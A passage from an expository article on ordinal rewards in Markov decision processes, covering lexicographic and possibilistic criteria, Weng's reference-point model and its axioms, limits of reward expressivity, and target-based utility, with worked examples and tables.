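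A worst-first rule applies the same idea from the other end of the scale. It first minimizes the share of r1, then breaks ties by minimizing the share of r2. In the two-state example it selects policy A, which never yields "none". The two rules therefore choose opposite policies, although both use only the ranking and respect dominance.

Where safety is at stake, the designer may want a rule under which no amount of reward can make up for added risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. The agent has to track both its probability of staying safe and its expected reward, and it compares plans by reward only when they are equally safe. In the paper's example, an agent has four steps and some of the states carry a 10% risk of disaster. From one state, it goes left and gives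 up a high reward because that route is safer. From another, the two directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the larger reward. The drawback is that the agent will take a detour of any length to reduce the risk by even one in a billion.

Shakerinava and colleagues also explain why no single number can represent such preferences. Expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if one outcome lies between two others, some gamble between those two is as good as the middle one. If "small" is as good as an 80% chance of "big" and a 20% chance of "none", then its number is 0.8 on a scale from 0 for "none" to 1 for "big". Under the best-first rule no such gamble exists, because any chance of "big" beats a certain "small", and a gamble with no chance of "big" is just "none", which is worse than "small". Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other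 standard axioms but not continuity correspond to lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order, and Shakerinava and colleagues extend his theorem to MDPs.

In any one finite MDP, a designer can imitate a lexicographic rule with ordinary rewards, because there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies to compare. The designer can do this by making the step to the top reward level sufficiently large, the next step down smaller but still large, and so on. The required step sizes depend on the MDP, so no single set of rewards works for all of them.

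### Earlier ordinal models

Long before Weng, Mitten proposed in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) to replace the numeric objective of a multi-stage problem with preference relations. Dynamic programming works through the stages one at a time and keeps only the best way to continue, as in the Bellman equation. Mitten gave conditions on the preferences under which this procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. He also had in mind an interactive version, in which a computer presents the alternatives at each stage and the decision maker picks the best. Sobel extended the approach to processes that never end in 1975, and *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* later generalized several of his results.

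Mitten's decision maker has to compare courses of action in each state, whereas Weng's only has to rank the rewards of single steps. Ranking rewards is a much smaller task, but it leaves some pairs of courses of action unranked because neither dominates the other.

Possibilistic MDPs go further than Weng's model by making the uncertainty ordinal too. In the version that Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018) describe in *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, each next state has a degree of possibility between 0 (impossible) and 1 (entirely possible), and each state has a degree of satisfaction on the same scale. Only the order of the degrees carries meaning, so minimum and maximum take the place of products and sums. A history is as possible as its least possible step and as satisfying as its worst state. An optimistic decision maker scores a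 policy by

the maximum over histories of min(possibility, satisfaction),

and a pessimistic one by

the minimum over histories of max(1 − possibility, satisfaction).

In an example from Ben Amor and colleagues, the owner of a startup is rich but unknown, with satisfaction 0.5, and can either save money or advertise. An owner who saves most plausibly stays rich and unknown, but may become poor, with possibility 0.2 and satisfaction 0.3. Advertising makes the owner rich and famous, with satisfaction 0.7. Over two steps, advertising and then saving never leads to a state below 0.5, while saving throughout can lead to poverty. Advertising first is clearly better, yet the optimistic criterion gives both plans 0.5, because each has an entirely possible history whose worst state is at 0.5. The pessimistic criterion also gives both 0.5. Ben Amor and colleagues call this the drowning effect, because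 one plausible history determines the score and hides the differences elsewhere. They propose a lexicographic comparison instead, which sorts the degrees within each history, then sorts the histories, and compares two policies entry by entry until it finds a difference. The optimistic version of this rule ranks advertising and then saving above saving throughout.

The original criteria would be a poor fit for Weng's robot. Taking the minimum ranks a path with one dangerous step equal to a path with fifty, while counting the dangerous steps distinguishes them. The possibilistic model also puts plausibility and satisfaction on one scale, so the designer must say how degrees of one compare with degrees of the other. Weng's main objection is that possibility degrees can be unsuitable when the system behaves randomly. Ben Amor and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can supply transition probabilities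 but may not supply possibilities, which experts may then have to provide. Their model is better suited to problems that lack the data to estimate probabilities.

### Which preferences guarantee an optimal policy

A complete ranking of policies doesn't ensure that a best policy exists. Even if one does, the ranking may imply a value function, in which case the decision maker has supplied numbers indirectly. Henig (1994), in *Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems*, remarks that neither Mitten nor Sobel tried to verify whether their preference orders imply such a function.

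In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) answer both questions for processes with a fixed number of steps. Their agent may see only part of the state, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. A single preference relation ranks the probability distributions over complete histories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to.

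Even if a preference relation is total and transitive, meaning that it ranks every pair without cycles, there may be no policy that is optimal at every point. In one counterexample, an agent chooses twice between two actions, a0 and a1, and a fair coin determines what it observes after each choice. As long as both results of the first toss are possible, distributions with fewer a1 actions are better. But among distributions in which the agent is certain to have begun with a0 and made a particular observation, those with more a1 actions are better. The best initial plan therefore always avoids a1, but if the agent begins with a0 and makes that observation, a1 becomes the better choice, so no policy is optimal at both points.

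The missing condition is consistency, which requires that if distribution B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and any third distribution C is at least as good as the same gamble between A and C. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a total, transitive and consistent relation always has a deterministic optimal policy. The proof works backwards from the last step. After each history, the agent takes the action that leads to the best distribution, given the choices already fixed for later steps. Consistency ensures that combining the best continuations, weighted by their probabilities, is at least as good as combining any others with the same weights. The Bellman equation is the special case in which a reward function expresses the preferences.

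For a reward function to express a preference, the preference must satisfy continuity and the converse of consistency, as well as consistency itself. The converse is that if the gamble with B is at least as good as the gamble with A, then B is at least as good as A. A preference that violates continuity or the converse can still have an optimal policy, even though no reward function expresses it. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of an agent that ranks plans by expected utility when they carry no unacceptable risk, and only by the size of the risk when they do. Two safe plans of different quality then become equally good when each is mixed with the same small chance of disaster, which violates the converse. A second example is an agent that uses one criterion to break ties in another. Its preference satisfies the converse but not continuity, for the same reason as the lexicographic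 rules.

The theorem also covers preferences over the discounted frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair. If the preference relation is total, transitive and consistent, a Markov process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken so far. Ordinal reward levels depend only on states and actions, so the theorem applies to any such relation that compares policies by the discounted share of each reward level.

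Stochastic dominance is transitive and consistent but not total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Both lexicographic rules meet all the conditions. In a version of the two-state example that ends after a fixed number of steps, each rule has an optimal policy, but the two policies differ in state 1 at every step except the last.

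## The reference-point model

Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked. The lexicographic rules rank them, but only by ruling out trade-offs between reward levels. Weng looked for a rule that ranks every pair, agrees with dominance and allows trade-offs. His rule compares each policy's rewards with a fixed reference point, a distribution over reward levels, and prefers the policy whose rewards match or beat the reference more often. He derived it from five axioms about counts of rewards.

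### The five axioms

The axioms concern count vectors such as N = (N1, …, Nn). The notation N ≿ M means that N is at least as good as M, N ≻ M means that N is better, and N ∼ M means that the two are equally good. The vector e_k stands for a single reward r_k.

1. The preference ranks any two vectors and is transitive: N ≿ M or M ≿ N, and if N ≿ M and M ≿ K, then N ≿ K.
2. Adding the same reward to both sides changes nothing: N ≿ M exactly when N + e_k ≿ M + e_k, for every level r_k.
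3. Any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any other: if N ≻ M, then for all vectors K and L there is a whole number m such that mN + K ≿ mM + L.
4. The preference respects the ranking of the levels: e_n ≿ … ≿ e_1.
5. One level, r_z, is neutral, so receiving it is neither good nor bad: N + e_z ∼ N.

Weng considers these axioms natural, and standard MDPs satisfy the first three. The lexicographic rules violate the third, because they allow no trade-offs between levels.

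### From the axioms to a reference point

The first three axioms already imply numeric rewards. Weng's proof relies on a theorem from measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent comparisons. In the standard example, length, one lays rods end to end and checks which row is longer. These comparisons are enough to assign each rod a length so that a row's length is the sum of its rods' lengths. Collections of rewards behave the same way, except that one combines them by adding the counts of each reward.

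Suppose "none" is neutral and "big" is worth 1. If five "small" are better than four "big", then "small" is worth more than 4/5, or 0.8. If six "small" are worse than five "big", it is worth less than 5/6, or about 0.83. Axiom 1 guarantees that every such comparison has an answer. Axiom 2 makes the answers consistent, because if one collection is better than another, ten copies of it are better than ten copies of the other. Axiom 3 ensures that "small" is not too slight to register against "big" at all. Further comparisons narrow the value down to a single number u("small"), and the same works for every level:

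N ≿ M exactly when N1 × u(r1) + … + Nn × u(rn) ≥ M1 × u(r1) + … + Mn × u(rn).

Weng states axiom 2 only for whole rewards, but discounted counts are usually fractions, so the axiom has to hold for fractional amounts too. Otherwise, the axioms would allow a rule that gives "none", "small" and "big" the weights 0, 1 and 2, adds up the weighted counts and rounds the total down. This rule satisfies all five axioms as Weng states them, but it ranks one "small" above nothing and half a "small" equal to nothing, which no weighted sum can do.

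The last two axioms turn the weights into a reference point. Suppose the worst level, r1, is neutral. Axiom 5 then sets u(r1) to 0. The step up to level r_k is p_k = u(r_k) − u(r_k−1), and Axiom 4 ensures that no step is negative. Weng can therefore treat the steps as the amounts in a second collection of rewards, with p_2 of r2, p_3 of r3 and so on. This collection is the reference point.

The value of a level is the sum of the steps that lead up to it, u(r_k) = p_2 + … + p_k. The value of N is therefore the sum of N_k × p_j over all pairs in which r_k is at least as good as r_j. Each product counts the ways to pair a reward r_k from the policy with a reward r_j from the reference, so the total is the number of pairings in which the policy's reward is at least as good as the reference's. Weng proves that a preference satisfies the axioms if and only if it corresponds to some reference point.

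### The formula and the solution procedure

In 2012, Weng wrote the rule in terms of shares. Let f_k be the discounted share of level r_k among a policy's rewards, and p_k its share in the reference. The policy's score is

f_1 × p_1 + f_2 × (p_1 + p_2) + … + f_n × (p_1 + … + p_n).

The sum in each bracket is that level's induced reward, the chance that the level is at least as good as a reward drawn from the reference. So the score is the chance that a reward drawn from the policy is at least as good as one drawn independently from the reference. It now includes p_1, but this adds the same amount to every policy's score. Induced rewards never fall as the levels rise, so the score agrees with stochastic dominance.

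Suppose the reference in the two-state example yields 10% "none", 80% "small" and 10% "big". The induced rewards are then 0.1 for "none", 0.9 for "small" and 1 for "big". Policy A yields only "small" and scores 0.9. Policy B yields 80% "big" and 20% "none" and scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so policy A is better with this reference.

To find an optimal policy, the designer follows these steps:

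1. Find the reference's share of each level. If the reference is an existing policy, the recursion for expected counts provides the shares.
2. Add up the shares from the worst level upwards to get the induced rewards.
3. Replace each ordinal reward in the MDP with its induced reward.
4. Solve the resulting MDP with any standard method, such as value iteration.

The last step of the example compares two actions in state 1. Under policy A, state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and state 2 is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1. Taking the second action once and then returning to policy A is worth 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.7, which is less than 1.8, so policy A is optimal.

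Since the last step is an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy is always stationary and deterministic, and finding it takes hardly more work than with numeric rewards. This depends on the reference being fixed. Weng also considered comparing policies directly with each other, but rejected the idea because the comparisons can form cycles.

### Preferences that violate the axioms

Axiom 1 requires the designer to compare every pair. The designer can judge two things equally good, but cannot leave them uncompared. Bowling, Martin and colleagues discuss a similar requirement in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) and mention that some philosophers consider the virtues of justice and mercy incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can only encode goals that involve no incomparability. In Weng's model, the problem arises when the levels describe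 different kinds of harm, such as injured people and damaged property, because the designer must place them all in a single ranking.

Counting rewards already ignores their order. Axiom 2 also makes each reward's contribution independent of all the others. Suppose a robot's casing can survive three dangerous steps but not a fourth. When the robot is new, its designer may prefer one dangerous and one safe step to two mildly dangerous ones. If both histories also contain three earlier dangerous steps, the designer will prefer the two mildly dangerous ones, because a fourth dangerous step would destroy the robot. Axiom 2 forbids this reversal. The designer can again avoid the problem by adding states and levels.

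The value of a step can depend on the whole route. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. The agent can jump down to the next path but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps, and looks for rewards that fit these routes and the high path. In his illustration, these rewards give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No fixed discount factor solves the problem, although Pitis sees nothing obviously irrational in the utilities.

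*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps the completeness, transitivity and continuity axioms, but pairs every plan with a variable that the agent updates as events unfold. Whether the agent finds a plan attractive can therefore depend on what has already happened.

Axiom 3 rules out absolute prohibitions. Suppose a medical system has the levels "death", "no change" and "cure". If a cure is better than no change, then some number of cures must make up for one death, and the reference determines that number. With a reference of 99.9% "no change" and 0.1% "cure", the induced rewards are 0, 0.999 and 1. Compared with no change, a death lowers the reward by 0.999 and a cure raises it by 0.001, so 999 cures make up for one death. The number grows as cures become rarer in the reference, but it stays finite unless the reference contains no cures, in which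 case a cure is worth no more than no change.

A prohibition without exceptions may be undesirable, since the lexicographic agents described earlier would accept any detour to reduce a risk by one in a billion. Many designers want something less extreme, such as a limit, but limits also violate the axioms. Suppose the aim is to get as many "big" rewards as possible while keeping the share of "none" at or below 10%. A history with 85 "big" and 15 "none" breaks the limit, so one with 95 "small" and 5 "none" is better. Adding 100 "small" to each lowers the shares of "none" to 7.5% and 2.5%. Both histories are then within the limit, so the one with 85 "big" is now better, and this reversal violates axiom 2.

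### The limits of additive rewards

The model produces an MDP with a fixed numeric reward for each state and action, so it can represent only the preferences that such rewards can represent. Researchers have studied these limits in connection with the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a numeric reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of histories. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. No such reward function makes the four policies that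 do this better than all the others.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and should take action a in either one of them and action b in the other. The acceptable policies are then "a, b" and "b, a", where the first letter is the action in the first state. A policy's value is a number for its action in the first state plus a number for its action in the second. The values of "a, b" and "b, a" therefore add up to the same total as the values of "a, a" and "b, b", so the two acceptable policies can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones.

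Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings rewards could not express some of the sets. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A linear program can check efficiently whether rewards can express a given task and, if so, find them. The program uses the expected discounted visits to each state, from which Weng's expected counts can also be derived. However, a variant of the problem in which rewards can take only finitely many values is NP-hard. Some tasks can also be expressed in each of several environments, but not with the same rewards in all of them.

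Bowling and colleagues reply that the problem is with the tasks. They define a goal as a preference between distributions over histories and prove that rewards can express a goal if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Completeness and transitivity correspond to Weng's axiom 1, and continuity has the same role as his axiom 3. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

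The two-state task violates the fifth axiom because whether a or b is better in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. Adding the earlier action to the state solves the problem. Similarly, an agent on a grid can learn to keep its direction if the state records its last move and the reward depends on repeating it. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the task is to take a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks from the start, since policies that differ only in an unreached state produce the same histories.

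This theorem states only the conditions under which rewards suffice, although *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that it has settled the reward hypothesis. A designer may have good reasons to violate those conditions. For example, limits of the kind described above violate independence and continuity. Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that a designer can express any set of deterministic policies by using several reward functions instead of one. Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power comes from giving up at least one axiom.

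Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined rules that combine several reward functions. They proved that a single reward function can reproduce such a rule's ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes lexicographic rules, rules that maximize the smallest of several totals, and rules that require a total to reach a threshold. They also considered instructions about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Rewards can express this instruction in any one environment, but someone must first work out which states allow a return.

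These results assume that the rewards must reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If the designer only cares about the best policy, and that policy is stationary and deterministic, suitable rewards always exist. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the rewards must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Hand-picked reward numbers have the same limits as a reference point, so these limits are no reason to prefer them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward numbers as a notation whose meaning is a preference between policies. In these terms, a reference point is another notation for the same class of preferences.

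### The neutral level

Once the reward numbers are fixed, moving the neutral level adds the same constant to all of them, which makes no difference when histories have equal length. In Weng's 2011 formulas, however, the neutral level also affects how a reference is converted into numbers. Each level above neutral gets a positive reward equal to the sum of the reference's shares from the level just above neutral up to and including that level. Each level below neutral gets a negative reward equal to minus the sum of the shares from that level up to the one just below neutral. Neither sum includes the reference's share of the neutral level.

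With the reference used above (10% "none", 80% "small", 10% "big"), the choice of neutral level changes the optimal policy:

| Neutral level | "none" | "small" | "big" | Average, policy A | Average, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "none" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| "small" | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| "big" | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.18 |

The reason is how ties are counted. When all rewards are positive, a tie with the reference counts as a win, but when all are negative, only a strictly better reward wins. Policy A always yields "small" and the reference yields it 80% of the time, so most of their comparisons are ties. The 2012 formula has no neutral level and counts every tie as a win.

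When episodes differ in length, the neutral level also affects when it is worthwhile to end one. By axiom 5, a step at the neutral level is worth exactly as much as no step at all, so it is worthwhile to prolong an episode for above-neutral steps and to end it to avoid below-neutral ones.

Suppose Weng's robot has a reference of 60% "safe", 20% "mildly dangerous", 10% "dangerous" and 10% "very dangerous" steps. The 2012 formula gives induced rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. One path to the goal has two safe steps and one dangerous step, and another has ten mildly dangerous steps. Without discounting, the short path is worth 2.2 and the long one 4, so the robot takes the long one only because it has more steps. The probability interpretation also fails, because a reward drawn from the short path has a 73% chance of matching or beating one drawn from the reference, compared with 40% for the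 long path. Maximizing the sum of induced rewards maximizes the number of wins, which is the same as maximizing their share only if all histories are equally long.

If "safe" is neutral, the 2011 formulas give rewards of 0, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The short path is worth −0.3 and the long one −2, so the robot takes the short one. But if the robot can wait somewhere safe forever, it will never accept any danger to reach the goal, since waiting has a reward of 0. The designer also needs a level above "safe" for reaching the goal.

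### The contrast with prospect theory

The term "reference point" is better known from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In their theory, the reference point is a single outcome, usually the status quo, and people judge other outcomes as gains or losses relative to it. A salary of 40,000 is a gain for someone who expected 35,000 and a loss for someone who expected 45,000. People weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size and distort probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to small ones.

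Weng's neutral level is closer to prospect theory's reference point than his own reference point is, because it separates good rewards from bad ones. His reference point is normally a whole distribution, and all that matters is whether a reward matches or beats a draw from it, not by how much. The model doesn't give losses extra weight or distort probabilities. Once the reference point is fixed, the agent maximizes an expected value, a standard that people depart from according to prospect theory.

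### Single rewards and whole histories

The model compares a single reward from the policy with a single reward from the reference, not one complete run with another. Two policies with the same expected counts therefore get the same score, even if their complete runs are very different, as in the earlier coin-tossing example.

Weng argues that a reference point can also help when an MDP's numeric rewards are known. The optimal policy maximizes the average total reward, so he considers it best only if the agent applies it many times. If the agent will apply a policy only once or a few times, he says, the designer can do better by using the optimal policy as the reference and looking for a policy that beats it as often as possible. He doesn't compute an example.

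The claim is plausible when there is only one decision. Suppose the agent can take 3 points for certain or a gamble that yields 0, 1, 2 or 20 points with equal probability. The gamble is optimal because it averages 5.75 points. With the gamble as the reference, the certain 3 points score 0.75 and the gamble scores only 0.625, so under the model the agent takes the 3 points. In a single run, this choice beats the gamble 75% of the time.

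Suppose a run consists of 20 of these decisions. The shares in the reference are the same as before, so the model's policy still takes 3 points every time, for a total of 60. Gambling every time yields 115 on average. In about 91% of runs, 20 comes up at least three times, which is enough to reach 60 without the other results. The model's policy gives the higher reward in most comparisons between single rewards but the lower total in most comparisons between whole runs, even though each policy runs only once. Always taking 3 points gives the higher total in 56% of runs with two decisions but in only 42% of runs with three.

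A designer who wants the best chance of winning a single run needs a rule based on totals, so the best action may depend on how much the agent has already collected. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. To keep the variance of its total low, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. A policy based only on the current state cannot do this unless the state records the first reward.

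Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, then the totals under one are a linear function of the totals under the other. The chance of beating a whole run of the reference policy rises with the total, but usually not linearly. Fixed rewards for single steps, including those that a reference point induces, therefore generally cannot represent that chance.

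Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one path. The designer can then put the reward at the end of each branch. If the reward levels rank complete outcomes and every earlier step is neutral, each comparison with the reference compares whole runs, and Weng's claim holds.

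## Choosing a reference point, and whether it replaces the numbers

Weng's procedure ends with an ordinary MDP whose rewards are numbers between 0 and 1. Formally, the reference point is only an indirect way of choosing those numbers. Weng conceded in 2012 that the approach "boils down to standard MDPs", but he thinks it still matters where the numbers come from.

### From numbers to a reference point and back

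A designer can convert any numbers that respect the ranking into a reference point. As in the proof from the axioms, each level's share comes from the step up to it from the level below, but here the designer divides each step by the distance from the worst level to the best so that the shares add up to 1. The numbering 0, 1, 2 gives a reference of 50% "small" and 50% "big", and the numbering 0, 9, 10 gives one of 90% "small" and 10% "big". In 2017 Weng used the same steps to weight the counts of rewards at or above each level, but did not mention a reference.

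A reference point doesn't reduce how many numbers the designer has to choose either. With n levels there are n shares, which add up to 1, so the designer can choose n − 1 of them. The share of the worst level doesn't affect the ranking of policies (unless it is 100%), because every reward matches or beats that level. For example, if the designer adds "none" to the 50–50 reference until all three levels have a share of one third, the induced rewards become 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are still evenly spaced. The designer is therefore left with n − 2 numbers to choose, as many as in an ordinary MDP.

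Weng uses the conversion to interpret common reward functions. With two levels, the reference is a coin toss between them, and the coin's bias doesn't matter. With evenly spaced levels, the reference is a uniform distribution. A designer who numbers four levels of danger, from "very dangerous" to "safe", as 0, 1, 2, 3 by default is therefore comparing the robot with one that spends a quarter of its steps at each level. Few designers would choose that robot as their standard. But the interpretation isn't unique, since a reference that spends a third of its steps at each of the upper three levels gives the same spacing.

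### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

The identity behind all this is older than Weng's model. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, proved it for choices between lotteries. Expected utility theory gives each prize x a number U(x) and ranks lotteries by their average. If the utilities are bounded, one can rescale them to run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. They then behave like cumulative probabilities, so there is a random prize V, called the benchmark, for which U(x) is exactly the chance that V is no better than x. Averaging over the prizes of a lottery X gives

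expected utility of X = probability that X is at least as good as V,

as long as V is independent of X. The prizes don't have to be money, because the argument also works for other prizes that the decision maker can rank.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi think this explains why, in utility theory, changing the utilities without changing their order preserves the ranking of sure prizes but can change the ranking of lotteries. In their version, comparing a prize with the benchmark requires only the order. Numbers are needed for the probability that the comparison succeeds. They call the result "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment", which also describes Weng's model, in which the designer ranks the levels and the frequencies come from the reference.

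In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) proved the same equivalence under Leonard Savage's axioms, where probabilities are the decision maker's own judgements. They call the benchmark a target and intended the approach for practical use. If "small" is as good as an 80% chance of "big" and a 20% chance of "none", its utility is 0.8. As a utility, this number isn't the probability of any event, but in their approach it is the probability that "small" meets the target. Bordley and LiCalzi call meeting the target a "potentially observable event". Borch had developed a closely related approach in 1968.

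They expect targets to be easier to elicit because people then only have to judge probabilities, but they don't test this. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* likewise describes targets as more natural for some kinds of decisions, though the resulting preferences are equivalent to conventional ones. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* finds that this equivalence can fail with several attributes, because some utility functions don't correspond to any target. Weng's model avoids this problem by requiring the designer to put everything into a single ranking.

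The equivalence also requires the benchmark to be independent of the options. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) characterize standard expected utility as the special case where this holds. Suppose half of all days are wet, and the reference robot's steps are mildly dangerous on dry days and dangerous on wet ones. One new policy does the same, and another does the reverse. Both produce each danger level half the time, so each has a 75% chance of matching or beating an independent draw from the reference. But when compared with the reference on the same day, the first policy always matches it, while the second does worse on every dry day. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) therefore makes the choice depend on both the option's own distribution and how the option and the benchmark vary together.

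Weng's model always uses independent draws, so it ranks these two policies equally. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest a separate target for each state of the world, such as one target rate of return under high inflation and another under low inflation. In an MDP, the designer could include the weather in the state and use one reference for wet days and another for dry days. The rewards would again be numeric, but the same level of danger could have a different number on wet days than on dry days.

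### Whether a reference justifies the numbers

Weng replies to the sceptic that his model is still ordinal in the sense that nobody sets the numbers arbitrarily. They come from a carefully chosen reference point, which gives them a justification and a natural interpretation that hand-picked numbers lack. If asked why "small" is worth 0.9, the designer can answer that the present system gets "small" or worse on 90% of its steps, and anyone can check this by watching the system.

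The reply works only as well as the reference matches the designer's goal. A reference's frequencies measure how common the levels are, not how much they matter. In the medical example of the previous section, 999 cures made up for one death because the reference contained 0.1% cures. If it had contained 0.2% cures and 99.8% "no change", the number would have been 499, although a death would be just as bad and a cure just as good. A designer who wants to match or beat the present system as often as possible should accept both figures. But if the designer wants to weigh deaths against cures, the frequencies don't measure what is needed, however precise they are.

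Castagnoli and Li Calzi also found it hard to say what their benchmark stands for. It could be what people expect to get if they walk away from the choice, a minimum requirement that they don't know exactly, or what someone in their position can fairly expect. None of these readings completely convinces them, but they find all three more illuminating than the usual intuitions about utility. An existing policy in an MDP fits the first reading well, because it is what the designer gets by changing nothing.

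Weng also concedes that his approach "moves the difficulty" from setting the reward values to picking a reference point, and that the choice may not be obvious. In 2013, Weng and colleagues noted that an optimal agent with ordinal rewards is "behaviorally equivalent" to one with suitable numeric rewards. They estimated those numeric rewards from a tutor's comparisons instead of asking someone to pick a reference point.

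### Levels, distributions, histories and policies

Weng suggests four kinds of reference point. The simplest is a single level, r_k. Every reward at or above r_k counts as 1 and every lower reward as 0, so the agent maximizes the share of rewards at r_k or better. The designer doesn't need to supply frequencies. But this reduces the whole scale to two values, which leaves many policies tied. In the two-state example, the reference "small" selects policy A, "big" selects policy B, and "none" makes all policies equally good.

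The designer can also write down a distribution over the levels, but then the sceptic's objection applies in full. Shares of 10% "none", 80% "small" and 10% "big" are equivalent to the numbers 0, 0.89 and 1, and are no easier to justify unless they come from statistics or an agreed standard.

A history is easier to find in some problems. In Weng's robot example, the states are positions and the actions are directions of movement. The ground can be slippery and the motors are imprecise, so the robot doesn't always move as directed. Past observations show that some zones are more dangerous than others. A designer who can't assign a numerical reward to a dangerous step may still be able to identify an acceptable path and count the steps at each level of danger.

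If there are several acceptable paths, Weng suggests averaging their counts, which is also one way to combine several people's views. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss groups whose members share a target but disagree about what would meet it, and averaging their probabilities is a well-known solution. Suppose one engineer's reference path has only mildly dangerous steps and another's has only safe ones. With the averaged reference, a mildly dangerous step is worth 0.5 and a safe one 1. When members have separate targets, Bordley and LiCalzi also consider requiring an outcome to meet all of them, which means multiplying the probabilities if the targets are independent. Under that rule, a mildly dangerous step is worth 0. The engineers would have to agree on one of these rules before they had any rewards.

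The last option is to use a policy as the reference point. Weng's example is a computer-controlled player in a strategy game such as Stratagus, which must decide the order in which to construct buildings and units. The state describes the game board, and each action constructs something. It is hard to put a number on the value of an early barracks, so he proposes using a good human player as the reference, through either recorded games or a policy inferred from them. He doesn't say what the reward levels would be, and the designer would still have to rank individual construction decisions, whose value may not be clear until much later in the game.

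A designer who wants to improve on an existing system can also use it as the reference. The optimal policy never scores lower than the existing one, because the existing one is also a candidate. The designer has to know the starting state, since the reference's expected counts depend on it. A robot that starts close to its goal may have a reference with only safe steps, while one that starts on the far side of the terrain has a reference with many dangerous ones. The two robots would then receive different numbers for the same level of danger.

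Neither of Weng's papers on the model reports an experiment. The robot and the game are sketches of possible uses, so they provide no evidence about how well designers choose reference points or how good the resulting policies are.

### Ties

Weng's formulas count a tie with the reference as a win or as no win, depending on the version and the neutral level. A third convention counts it as half a win. The choice of convention can affect which policy is optimal.

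The table below applies each convention to the discounted shares in the two-state example, a case Weng doesn't work out. Policy A yields only "small", and policy B yields 80% "big" and 20% "none".

| Reference | A tie counts as | "none" | "small" | "big" | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | a win | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Policy A | half a win | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
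| Policy A | no win | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Policy B | a win | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Policy B | half a win | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | no win | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

If ties count as wins, whichever policy is the reference scores best, so a designer who hopes to improve on the existing policy and uses it as the reference gets the same policy back. If ties count as half a win, B scores best against either reference. If ties don't count, the policy that isn't the reference scores best, so a designer who kept using the latest result as the next reference would alternate between A and B forever.

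The step up to a level depends on how ties are counted. If ties count as wins, the step equals the reference's share of that level. If they don't count, it equals the share of the level below, and if they count as half wins, it equals the average of the two shares. So when the reference consists entirely of "small", the first convention puts the whole distance between "none" and "small", the second puts it between "small" and "big", and the third divides it equally between those two steps.

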